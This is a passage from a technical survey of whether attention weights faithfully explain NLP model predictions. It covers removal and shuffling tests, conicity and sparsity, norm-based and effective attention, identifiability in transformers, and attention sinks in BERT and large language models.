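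The design of the two-text models also explains much of the difference. Their classifier receives a weighted average of the first text's hidden states, and the second text affects only the weights. If the weights are uniform, the classifier has no access to the second text, and accuracy on the sentence task falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels. This loss shows that the model can't work without attention, but it doesn't show that the darkest word in a heatmap is the reason for a particular answer.

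Vashishth and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that bears more directly on single predictions. They showed annotators 100 examples with the original attention weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and asked whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the annotators said yes for 84% of the film reviews and 98.5% of the questions about short stories. After shuffling, the model still classified most of the reviews correctly, but it answered only 24% of the story questions correctly, so its answers to those questions depended on where the weights fell. In the reviews, the most heavily weighted words were usually relevant but could support either verdict. For example, the top three in "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." were "great", "too" and "bad".

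BERT didn't follow this pattern. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in its layers, accuracy fell substantially on a single-text task too. They attribute this to every token in BERT having its own query, so a weight doesn't depend only on one position's vector and fixed parameters. But shuffling whole layers is a drastic change, and it can't identify which words mattered.

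### Models built for more faithful attention

Some researchers tried to change the models so that their attention weights would be better explanations. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, blamed the LSTM's hidden states for being too similar to one another. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine between each of the $m$ hidden states and their mean $\bar{h}$:

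$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\cos(h_t,\bar{h})$$

If conicity is high, the hidden states point in roughly the same direction, and so does any weighted average of them. Changing the attention weights then makes little difference. On IMDb, the LSTM's hidden states had a conicity of 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions.

Mohankumar and colleagues added a penalty for conicity to the training objective. On IMDb, conicity fell to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy dropped more on questions about news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2%. In Serrano and Smith's removal test, the new models changed their decisions much sooner on several datasets, and shuffling the weights now changed the output considerably. The heatmaps also looked more sensible. In Yelp reviews, where punctuation made up 11% of the tokens, the original LSTM put 28.6% of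 its attention on punctuation and the new model put 3.1%. Annotators preferred the new heatmaps for 72% of the Yelp reviews, which is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

The penalty makes the weights matter to the averaged vector, but it doesn't force each hidden state to represent its own word. The evidence that the hidden states do so is indirect. The correlation between attention and the gradients of the input words was 65% higher on average than in the ordinary LSTM, though it was slightly lower on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The better heatmaps explain only the retrained models, not the LSTMs they replace.

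A second approach is to make attention sparse, so that most weights are exactly zero. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but sparsemax can. It replaces the scores with the closest set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0. A sparse heatmap is easier to read, and researchers had often assumed that it therefore explains more.

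Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found no support in three classification tasks for the idea that sparse attention is more interpretable. On IMDb, the correlation between attention and the importance of the input words fell as they made attention sparser. They also measured how widely the influence on each hidden state was spread over the input words, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). For the LSTM on IMDb, the spread was 0.72 with sparse attention (sparsemax) and 0.71 with softmax. Sparse attention could still point to a few influential hidden states, but those states depended on many words.

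Meister and colleagues suggest that a model trained with sparse attention may respond by spreading information more widely across its hidden states. If so, a word with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction through the hidden states of other words. The penalty on conicity changes the hidden states themselves, which may be why it worked better. However, Meister and colleagues also cite a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity made attention more useful as an explanation. By contrast, Bastings and Filippova describe work by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained models whose attention hides the words they rely on.

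### Objections to the tests

Bastings and Filippova repeat the usual objection to erasure, that a prediction may change because the altered input is unlike the training data rather than because the word was important. Serrano and Smith's rescaling solves only part of this problem. The new average still uses hidden states the encoder computed, but the attention layer might never have combined them that way.

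This objection weakens one of their two main findings more than the other. A strange internal state could easily cause a spurious change of label, so some of the small sets that the gradient ranking found may be artefacts. Strangeness is much less likely to explain why so many decisions stayed the same after the removal of the most heavily weighted items.

Madsen and colleagues avoided the problem through training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens, so it acquires a representation of "no information at this position". Masking a word later therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. This is a company's report on its own model, and the solution doesn't help with models trained in other ways. Researchers still use removal tests. The evaluation in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes comprehensiveness, which is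 how far the model's score falls without the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency, which is how far it falls when only those tokens remain.

Gradients can also mislead, because they describe the effect of a very small change, and in a network that fits its data well they can be close to zero even for an important input. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradients at several points between a blank input and the real one, so the result depends on the choice of blank. Serrano and Smith's comparison doesn't depend on the gradients being right, because they used them only to choose the order in which to remove inputs, then counted how many removals it took to change the decision. If removing a smaller set of inputs changes the decision, the attention ranking has missed that set, however it was found.

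Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that attention weights over text can't provide causal explanations, though they may support other kinds. On the philosophical account of causation they use, a causal explanation requires a surgical intervention, which changes one variable while everything else stays the same. They hold that nobody can intervene on attention in this way.

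In Serrano and Smith's procedure, the weights must sum to 1, so removing one item raises the weight of every other. This makes the effect of a single item hard to isolate, but intervening on the weights still seems possible. A researcher can hold the hidden states fixed and replace one complete set of weights with another, which is a well-defined intervention on the whole set. The result can support a causal claim about how the output layer responds to the weights, but not a claim about a single word.

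Bastings and Filippova ask what the explanation is for. In most of this debate, the goal is to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. They see no good reason to use attention for that goal. Saliency methods take account of the whole calculation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in it, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Convenience is the usual argument for attention, and they note that gradients are convenient too, since computing one takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network. They also cite work by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention did, even in translation.

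Their recommendation is convincing for that goal, but the developer still has to choose among saliency methods, some of which have given unreliable results. A score for each word also can't show how words combine. Bastings and Filippova accept both limits, and they consider attention's role inside a model a legitimate research subject.

Some researchers still use attention to explain predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case and offers its attention over sentences as a useful explanation. The researchers tested this by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking whether the predictions changed. This test supports the explanation only if removing other sentences changes the predictions less. Serrano and Smith's results show why the comparison should also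 include removing the sentences ranked highest by gradient.

### Tests on language models

Serrano and Smith warned that their method would be hard to apply to language models. When a model chooses the next word from a large vocabulary, almost any change might alter its top choice, so a changed decision is weak evidence of importance. Recent work has therefore used other measures.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a fixed bonus to their attention scores in every head of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA models. At the largest bonus, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% where it was measured. This had no effect on how well GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model used earlier context. The larger LLaMA model showed signs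 of harm, and OPT showed mixed effects that roughly cancelled out.

In OPT, however, replacing prepositions lowered the probability of the correct word more than replacing other tokens did at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the content of their hidden states, not through how much attention they receive.

Their experiment was small, with two random seeds for each LLaMA model. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, while the behaviour they wanted to improve involved distances of 40 to 90. The bonus also applied to every head at once, so a harmful shift in one head could have cancelled a useful shift in another. The results are a reason to doubt that more attention to a token means more influence, but they don't rule it out for particular heads.

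Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied sparse attention on a larger scale in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They fine-tuned existing language models with a switch on every attention weight that either keeps the weight or sets it to zero. Training minimised the number of weights kept while holding the prediction error close to its original level. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its possible connections between tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%. On average, a query in GPT-2 attended to far fewer than one token per head.

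The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads to account for 90% of their preference for the correct answer on test tasks. This makes it much easier to trace how a model moves information between tokens. Draye and colleagues didn't test whether the remaining weights point to the input words that matter, a test that sparse attention failed in Meister and colleagues' classifiers. The method also requires fine-tuning, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, so the clearer attention patterns belong to the modified model.

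## Value vectors and why a large weight can carry little

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors. Each vector's contribution depends on its length as well as its attention weight, but a heatmap shows only the weight. In Serrano and Smith's removal tests, multiplying the weight by a gradient gave a better ranking than the weight alone, partly because the gradient includes information about the vector that the weight lacks. Researchers who study transformers measure the vector directly.

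### Weight times vector

For position $i$, a head with attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ computes

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$. The matrix $W^V$ and the constant vector $b^V$ turn it into a value vector. $W^O$ is the part of the matrix multiplying the joined outputs of all the heads that applies to this head. Multiplying each value vector by $W^O$ before the sum gives the same result as multiplying the sum, so $f(x_j)$ is what position $j$ would contribute to the head's output at a weight of 1.

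Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose transformed vector $f(x_j)$ has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose transformed vector has length 3. The first token adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and the second adds one of length 0.3. The heatmap has a nearly black cell for the first token and a nearly white one for the second, although the second adds a vector more than three times as long.

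A plain gradient doesn't correct this, because the gradient of the output with respect to $f(x_j)$ is just $\alpha_{ij}$, which also leaves out the vector's length.

### Special tokens in BERT

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed norm-based analysis, which measures each token's contribution by the length, or norm, of its weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. They ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average within a head. In the head with the most variation, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so a weight of 0.05 on the longest vector would contribute as much as a weight of 0.66 on the shortest.

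Heatmaps of BERT often have dark columns for CLS, SEP, full stops and commas. By the norm-based measure, these tokens contributed little despite their large weights. Clark and colleagues had suspected that a head attends to SEP when it has nothing useful to collect. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS and −0.25 for full stops and commas, compared with −0.06 for all other tokens. BERT therefore tends to give SEP a short vector when it gives SEP a large weight, and the two largely cancel out. A dark SEP column doesn't show that BERT relies heavily on SEP.

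Rarer words also had longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its average vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for attention weight. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlation was still higher for length (0.69) than for weight (0.28). BERT seems to play down common words like "the" mainly by shortening their vectors, which a heatmap of the weights can't show.

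### Word alignments from a translation model

Kobayashi and colleagues also checked the norm-based measure against hand-made word alignments, which Ghader and Monz compared with attention weights. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and combined the cross-attention heads in a layer. For each English word, they then picked the German word with the largest weight and, separately, the one with the longest weighted vector.

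They also had to decide which English word a row of weights belongs to. At each step the decoder reads the word it has just produced and predicts the next one. When it reads "a" and predicts "student", its earlier layers attend mostly to "ein" and its later layers to "Schüler". Someone who labels the row "student" will therefore think the earlier layers picked the wrong word.

The table gives the alignment error rate, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better.

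| How the German word is chosen | Row labelled with the word read | Row labelled with the word predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight, best layer | 0.298 | 0.477 |
| Longest weighted vector, best layer | 0.250 | 0.414 |
| Largest weight, average over layers | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| Longest weighted vector, average over layers | 0.604 | 0.629 |

On the same data, the alignment programs fast-align and GIZA++ scored 0.284 and 0.210. With the right layer and label, the weighted vectors did better than fast-align but worse than GIZA++. Much of the improvement over the weights came from the end-of-sentence token, which often had a large weight but a short vector.

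When the rows were labeled with the word the model read, the layer with the longest weighted vectors on average was also the best layer, so a user could have found it without hand-made alignments. When they were labeled with the word the model predicted, the same rule chose a layer with an error rate of 0.830, so the rule works only for someone who already knows how to label the rows. Agreement with human alignments also doesn't prove faithfulness, as Ghader and Monz's results on verbs suggest.

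### Adding the residual connection and layer normalisation

The norm-based measure of 2020 covers only the attention heads. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended it to the residual connection and to layer normalisation, the operation that follows it in BERT. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned constant. If $y$ is the vector before normalisation and $y_j$ is the part of it that came from token $j$, that token's part afterwards is

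$$g(y_j)=\frac{y_j-m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma$$

where $m$ is the mean of the entries, $s$ their standard deviation, $\gamma$ the learned multipliers and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. The parts add up exactly to the output, apart from the learned constant. The formula does treat $s(y)$ as fixed, though every token helped to determine it.

Kobayashi and colleagues used these parts to measure how much of a position's new vector comes from other tokens. Their mixing ratio is the length of the part from all other tokens, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the part from the position itself. The table shows the average ratio over tokens and layers, in percent, as they included more of the calculation.

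| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weighted vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weighted vectors and the residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Weighted vectors, the residual connection and layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

If we look only at attention weights, BERT appears to build each vector almost entirely from other tokens. When the measure also includes the residual connection and layer normalisation, about four-fifths of each vector comes from the position's own input vector. This is mainly because the vector arriving through the residual connection is much longer than the one the heads produce. A heatmap of this measure has a dark diagonal, where each token meets itself, and pale cells elsewhere.

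Mixing varied widely around these averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% for single tokens in BERT-base. It was relatively high in the middle and later layers for masked tokens, whose original words BERT has to infer from the context. Most tokens in ordinary text aren't masked, and BERT's training largely rewards it for reproducing them, so it makes sense that their vectors change little in each layer. Small changes can still accumulate over 12 layers, which is why some researchers combine these maps across layers.

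### Adding the feed-forward layer

A feed-forward layer moves no information between positions, but it can still change how much one token influences another. The vector it receives already mixes information from several tokens, and the layer can strengthen one token's part and remove another's.

Suppose a vector is the sum of (−4, 1) from "dull" and (1, 2) from "French". The part from "dull" is longer, with a length of 4.1 compared with 2.2. The sum is (−3, 3), and setting negative entries to zero leaves (0, 3), which eliminates the entry where "dull" had most of its length. "French" is now the larger contributor, supplying 2 of the remaining 3.

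The non-linear step generally prevents a simple division of the output among the words, although each word's contribution is easy to identify in this example. Setting negative entries to zero in each part separately would give (0, 1) and (1, 2), which add up to (1, 3) instead of (0, 3). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, solved this with integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a blank input and the real one. They applied it only to the non-linear step, using a vector of zeros as the blank input. The contributions it assigns always add up to the actual output.

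They then compared each map before and after a component by rank correlation and reported 1 minus the correlation, so 0 means the ranking of the cells did not change. Averaged over layers, the feed-forward network changed the map by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, and layer normalisation changed it by 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. The feed-forward network often strengthened links between the pieces of one word or between the words of a name or set phrase, although this finding relies on 50 pairs per layer that one of the researchers labelled by hand.

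The residual connection and layer normalisation undid much of the feed-forward network's effect on the map. In most layers, the vector passing through the residual connection was more than twice as long as the network's output. The network's effect was also concentrated in a few entries with unusually large values, which layer normalisation shrank. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries that layer normalisation shrinks the most, the network's effect dropped to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. A map that stops at the feed-forward network would therefore show changes that mostly disappear by the end of the layer.

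### Length ignores direction

A norm-based map can also mislead, because long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the weighted vectors for three tokens are (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). Their lengths are 2, 2 and 1, so the map shades the first two tokens darkest. But those two vectors sum to zero, so the output is (0, 1), the third token's vector.

Projecting each contribution onto the output takes direction into account. If $v_j$ is the weighted vector from token $j$ and $y$ is their sum, the token's share is

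$$p_j=\frac{v_j\cdot y}{y\cdot y}$$

The shares always sum to 1. A negative share means the token's contribution opposed the final result. In the example, the shares are 0, 0 and 1.

These projection shares describe what the output is made of, not the effect of erasing a token. In the example, removing the first token would change the output from (0, 1) to (−2, 1), a large effect for a token with a share of 0. The mixing ratio in BERT is similar. It adds up the vectors from all the other tokens before measuring the length of the sum, so vectors that cancel lower the ratio even if each of those tokens would matter on its own.

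A measure can also project a token's contribution onto a direction for the prediction instead of onto the head's output. A language model scores each word in its vocabulary by the dot product of its final vector with a learned vector for that word. The dot product of $v_j$ with the learned vector for "film" estimates how far token $j$ raised or lowered the score for "film". In the recurrent classifiers, $\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$ is the same kind of measure, where $\theta$ is the direction that counts towards a positive classification. In a transformer, the estimate is most direct for the last layer, because later layers can transform or overwrite an earlier head's output.

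### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. In a transformer, we can sometimes find different weights that give exactly the same output without a search. Suppose the value vectors of three tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third is the average of the other two, so weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give the output (0.5, 0.5). In the first heatmap the head appears to ignore the third token, and in the second it appears to attend only to that token. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, but weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) also give (0.5, 0.5).

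Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, called attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They showed that the weights are generally not identifiable when the text has more tokens than the value vector has entries. In BERT-base a value vector has 64 entries, so at most 64 value vectors can be linearly independent. In a text of more than 64 tokens, some value vectors must be combinations of others, like the third token's in the example.

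The weights must also sum to 1, which removes one more degree of freedom, so the argument needs at least 66 tokens. They must stay positive, and they do if the change is small enough, because softmax weights all start above zero. In a film review of 179 tokens, the weights for one query can move in at least 114 independent directions without changing the head's output. These changes must be much smaller when nearly all the weight is on one token.

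The model computed one set of weights, and a viewer like BertViz draws it correctly. The problem is the inference from weights to output, since the head could have passed on the same vector with different weights. Norm-based analysis doesn't remove this problem. Weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) give contributions of length 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while weights of (0, 0, 1) give lengths of 0, 0 and 0.71, although the output is the same.

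### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed splitting each row of weights into a part that affects the head's output and a part that the value vectors cancel to zero. They called the first part effective attention. In the example, adding any multiple of (1, 1, −2) to the weights leaves the output unchanged, because the first two value vectors add up to twice the third. Removing the component in that direction turns both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so two different heatmaps that produce the same output become identical.

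In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the two diverged as texts grew longer. With effective attention, the peak of attention to SEP in the middle layers disappeared, which fits the finding that SEP contributes little.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared BERT's raw and effective attention on five language tasks, using a program trained on hand-labelled heatmaps to sort the attention matrices by shape. Vertical patterns, which mostly mean that every token attends to a special token, made up 27.9% of raw attention matrices and 11.5% of effective ones on a task of judging whether one text follows from another. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, the share fell from 35.5% to 13.6%. Effective attention gave less weight to SEP and punctuation and more to nouns and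 verbs.

Effective attention didn't reduce the weight on CLS, whereas the norm-based measure found that CLS contributed little, so the two corrections disagree about one of BERT's most heavily attended tokens. Some of the changes are also hard to explain. On a paraphrase task, vertical patterns fell from 31.8% to 13.0%, but Brunner and colleagues counted an average of only 58 tokens in that task's development examples, and at that length effective attention should usually equal ordinary attention. The difference could come from padding short texts to a common length, or from value vectors that are nearly linear combinations of one another.

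Effective attention values also can't be read as shares of a whole, because some can be negative and others greater than 1. Brunner and colleagues acknowledged the negative values but suggested that the sign might carry useful information. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, considered it a serious obstacle to explanation that the values no longer form a probability distribution. They proposed a version called efficient attention, which removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights, and claimed to prove that its values are never negative.

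A small counterexample shows that the proof is wrong. Three tokens with one-entry value vectors of 0, 1 and 10 and weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 give an output of 9.81. Efficient attention turns the weights into about −0.038, 0.063 and 0.975. The new weights sum to 1 and give the same output, but one of them is negative.

Naim and Asher also argue that attention weights that give the same prediction should have the same efficient attention, and they tested this with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method on recurrent classifiers. Their theory guarantees a match only if the two sets of weights produce the same weighted average from the same hidden states. That average is a long vector and the prediction is a single number computed from it, so many different averages can give the same prediction, and similar predictions don't imply the same efficient attention.

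A further objection applies to both methods. Suppose the head in the example gave nearly all its weight to the third token. Changing the first token's value vector would then hardly affect the output, yet effective attention assigns that token a third of the weight. Effective attention removes distinctions that can't be recovered from the output, including which token the head copied from when other tokens could have supplied the same content.

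### Whether a head could have produced the other weights

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raised an objection much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that attention isn't a primitive. A head can't output arbitrary weights because it computes them from queries and keys, which also have 64 entries each in a standard transformer. The full table of scores for a text therefore has at most 64 independent rows, and alternative weights count only if such a table could have produced them.

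To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer on film reviews and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review they built 1,000 alternative attention matrices that gave the same output. Every alternative needed a table of scores with more than 64 independent rows, which is more than the head can produce. They concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had claimed, though they still regard ordinary attention weights as prone to identifiability problems. But they generated the alternatives at random, and a random search could easily miss special cases that a head can produce.

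They proposed two changes to the model. Shorter queries and keys leave fewer alternative sets of weights. Longer value vectors remove the alternatives altogether up to a certain text length, and the model with this change adds the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. With value vectors of 512 entries, the weights were identifiable for texts of up to about 380 tokens. On film reviews, this version scored 87.7% with the usual key size of 64, compared with 80.3% for the standard design.

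Queries and keys with a single entry did even better in both designs, at 88.8% and 88.4%. Since a model can solve this task with such crude attention, the result is weak evidence that the changes would suit a model that needs precise attention.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a head as two separate calculations. The query-key circuit determines which positions the head attends to. The output-value circuit uses the value and output matrices, which make up $f$, to determine what the head copies from those positions. Softmax makes the query-key part non-linear, but the rest of the head is linear once the attention weights are fixed.

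An attention heatmap shows only the result of the query-key circuit. Suppose two heads attend from "film" to "dull" in "dull French film". One could copy the negative sentiment of "dull" and the other the fact that it is an adjective. Their heatmaps would be identical, but only the first head would help a sentiment classifier.

The reason a head attends to a token can also differ from what it copies. A head might attend to "dull" because the word's key marks it as an adjective, then copy its sentiment. Seeing the head link adjectives to nouns across many sentences shows something about the query-key circuit, but not what information the nouns receive. The same limit applies to the high scores that Clark and colleagues found for heads that track grammar.

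The query affects how much the head copies from a position, but not what it copies. If "film" and "French" both attend to "dull" in the same head, they receive the same vector, each scaled by its own attention weight. A researcher can therefore study the output-value circuit without choosing a query, by computing $f(x_j)$ for many tokens and checking which words that vector would make more likely if it reached the end of the model unchanged.

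BertViz's neuron view covers only the query-key half, while HeadVis covers both halves. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain why a head attends where it does, using pairs of interacting features. The results are built into attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's internal features lead to its output.

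## Attention sinks and special tokens

In many transformer heatmaps, one column is dark from top to bottom and most other cells are nearly white. The dark column usually belongs to SEP in BERT and to the first token, whatever it is, in language models such as GPT-2 and Llama. It appears in most heads and for almost any text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT gives SEP short vectors, which counts against reading the column as a sign that the model bases most of its predictions on a separator or an opening word. Their finding doesn't explain why the column is there or whether the model needs it.

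### SEP in BERT

*What Does BERT Look At?* gave the first detailed account. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, each with two SEP tokens. In layers 6 to 10, those two tokens together received more than half of the attention, compared with about 1/64 if heads spread their attention evenly. Heads in the early layers favoured CLS, and heads in the last layers favoured full stops and commas. A version of BERT trained on lower-cased text behaved similarly, so the pattern wasn't an accident of one training run.

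Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to SEP when the head's pattern doesn't apply, and called this a no-op, the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while most words that aren't nouns attend to SEP. Clark and colleagues preferred this to the explanation that SEP collects a summary of its passage for other heads to read. If it did, SEP should attend to the whole passage, but in the heads that attend to SEP, more than 90% of SEP's own attention goes to the two SEP tokens.

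"What Does BERT Look At?" (Clark et al., 2019) uses gradients to calculate how much BERT's error at predicting masked words would change if a single attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for SEP become very small, so attending slightly more or less to SEP makes little difference to the output.

The test has a limit that comes from how the gradient works. If $L$ is the error and $y_i$ the head's output at position $i$, then

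$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = f(x_j)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}$$

so a short vector $f(x_j)$ tends to give a small gradient. But this calculation changes one weight and leaves the rest of the row alone, whereas in a real row the other weights must rise when one falls. The result supports the view that SEP's own contribution matters little. It doesn't tell us what would happen if the attention went to other words instead.

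A special token's row can look quite different from its column. In BERT's last layer, CLS attends broadly, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues think CLS gathers information from the whole input there because the answer to one of BERT's training tasks is predicted from the final CLS vector.

### Language models that lose their first tokens

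Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the same pattern while working on an engineering problem. A language model that runs for a long time, such as a chatbot, has to store the keys and values of past tokens. Keeping only the most recent ones saves memory, but when Xiao and colleagues did this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, its predictions collapsed.

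They measured this with perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Stored tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Four line breaks worked nearly as well as the book's opening words, so the model's performance depended on having tokens in those positions, not on what the tokens were. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. They identified sinks from average heatmaps, without setting a threshold. In the Llama-2-7B heatmaps, the dark column that marks a sink begins after the first two layers.

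Their explanation starts from the rule that each row of weights sums to 1. The first tokens are a convenient place for spare attention because every later token can attend to them. If the first token holds 0.90 of a row and the program deletes it, every other weight in that row becomes ten times larger. A head that had been adding almost nothing now adds a full-strength average of the remaining tokens, and this happens in hundreds of heads at once.

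This fits with the gradient test on BERT. A model can depend on a sink to keep its other attention weights small even when the sink's contents are useless to it.

Dropping the first tokens hurt some models much more than others. It raised perplexity from 12.12 to 17.90 for Falcon-7B, but from about 15 to 460 for MPT-7B. Recomputing all the vectors from the recent tokens alone, which is slow, also kept perplexity low, presumably because the new first token can serve as the sink.

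### Counting sinks

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, replaced judgement by eye with a count. For each head they averaged the attention that all positions in a text of $T$ tokens pay to the first one:

$$\bar{\alpha}_1=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i1}$$

A head has a sink if the average is above 0.3. The sink rate is the percentage of heads with a sink. The table gives the rate for ordinary text, for tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and for a single token repeated throughout.

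| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Random tokens have no meaning to attend to, and most heads still have a sink, so the dark column says very little about the text under it. (The last column of the table bears on how different models produce sinks.)

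The count depends on the length of the text because the first few rows of a decoder's heatmap have few permitted cells, which raises the average in short texts. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an average of 0.07 over 64 tokens but 0.29 over 10 tokens, which is almost enough to count as a sink. Gu and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens.

The measured rate also depends on the threshold. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure on the Llama 3.1 family but required an average of 0.8. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter model was 46%, against 99% for the similar Llama 3 model in the table. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink differently. It adds up the attention a token receives from all positions and requires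 that total to be a large multiple, such as 1,000, of the average over tokens. Since every row sums to 1, that average is always 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With a multiple of 1,000, a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens therefore can't contain a sink.

Models acquire sinks during training. In the LLaMA-style models of about 60 million parameters that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and they disappeared when there was too little training data. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, that token became the sink. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, repeated this with the fixed token further along and found that the sink returned to the first position when the fixed token was more than about 16 tokens in.

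### How the first token attracts attention

The need for a sink comes from the softmax, but some mechanism must also give the first token a high score for nearly every query. Gu and colleagues traced this mechanism in LLaMA3-8B. From about the second layer, the vector at the first position is far longer than the others because a few of its entries have extremely large values, called massive activations. Layer normalisation then rescales the vector so that the huge entries remain large and the rest shrink, which leaves the first token's vector pointing in a direction unlike the others.

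The key matrix turns this vector into a key that is shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as most queries. A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a short key can still give a large dot product if it is closely aligned with the query. Suppose a query has length 20, the first token's key has length 4, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Their dot product is 64, while an ordinary key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 gives 20. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 8 and 2.5. In a text of 64 tokens, the first token then gets about 0.80 of the attention and each of the others about 0.003.

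The first token's value vector is also much shorter than average, so this large weight adds little to the head's output. Gu and colleagues tested whether this shortness matters by giving each head an extra key that belonged to no token and had a fixed value. Heads used this key as their sink far more often when it added nothing to the output. With a value of zero, 73% of heads used it and none used the first token. With a value of length 20, 1.5% used it and 26% went back to the first token.

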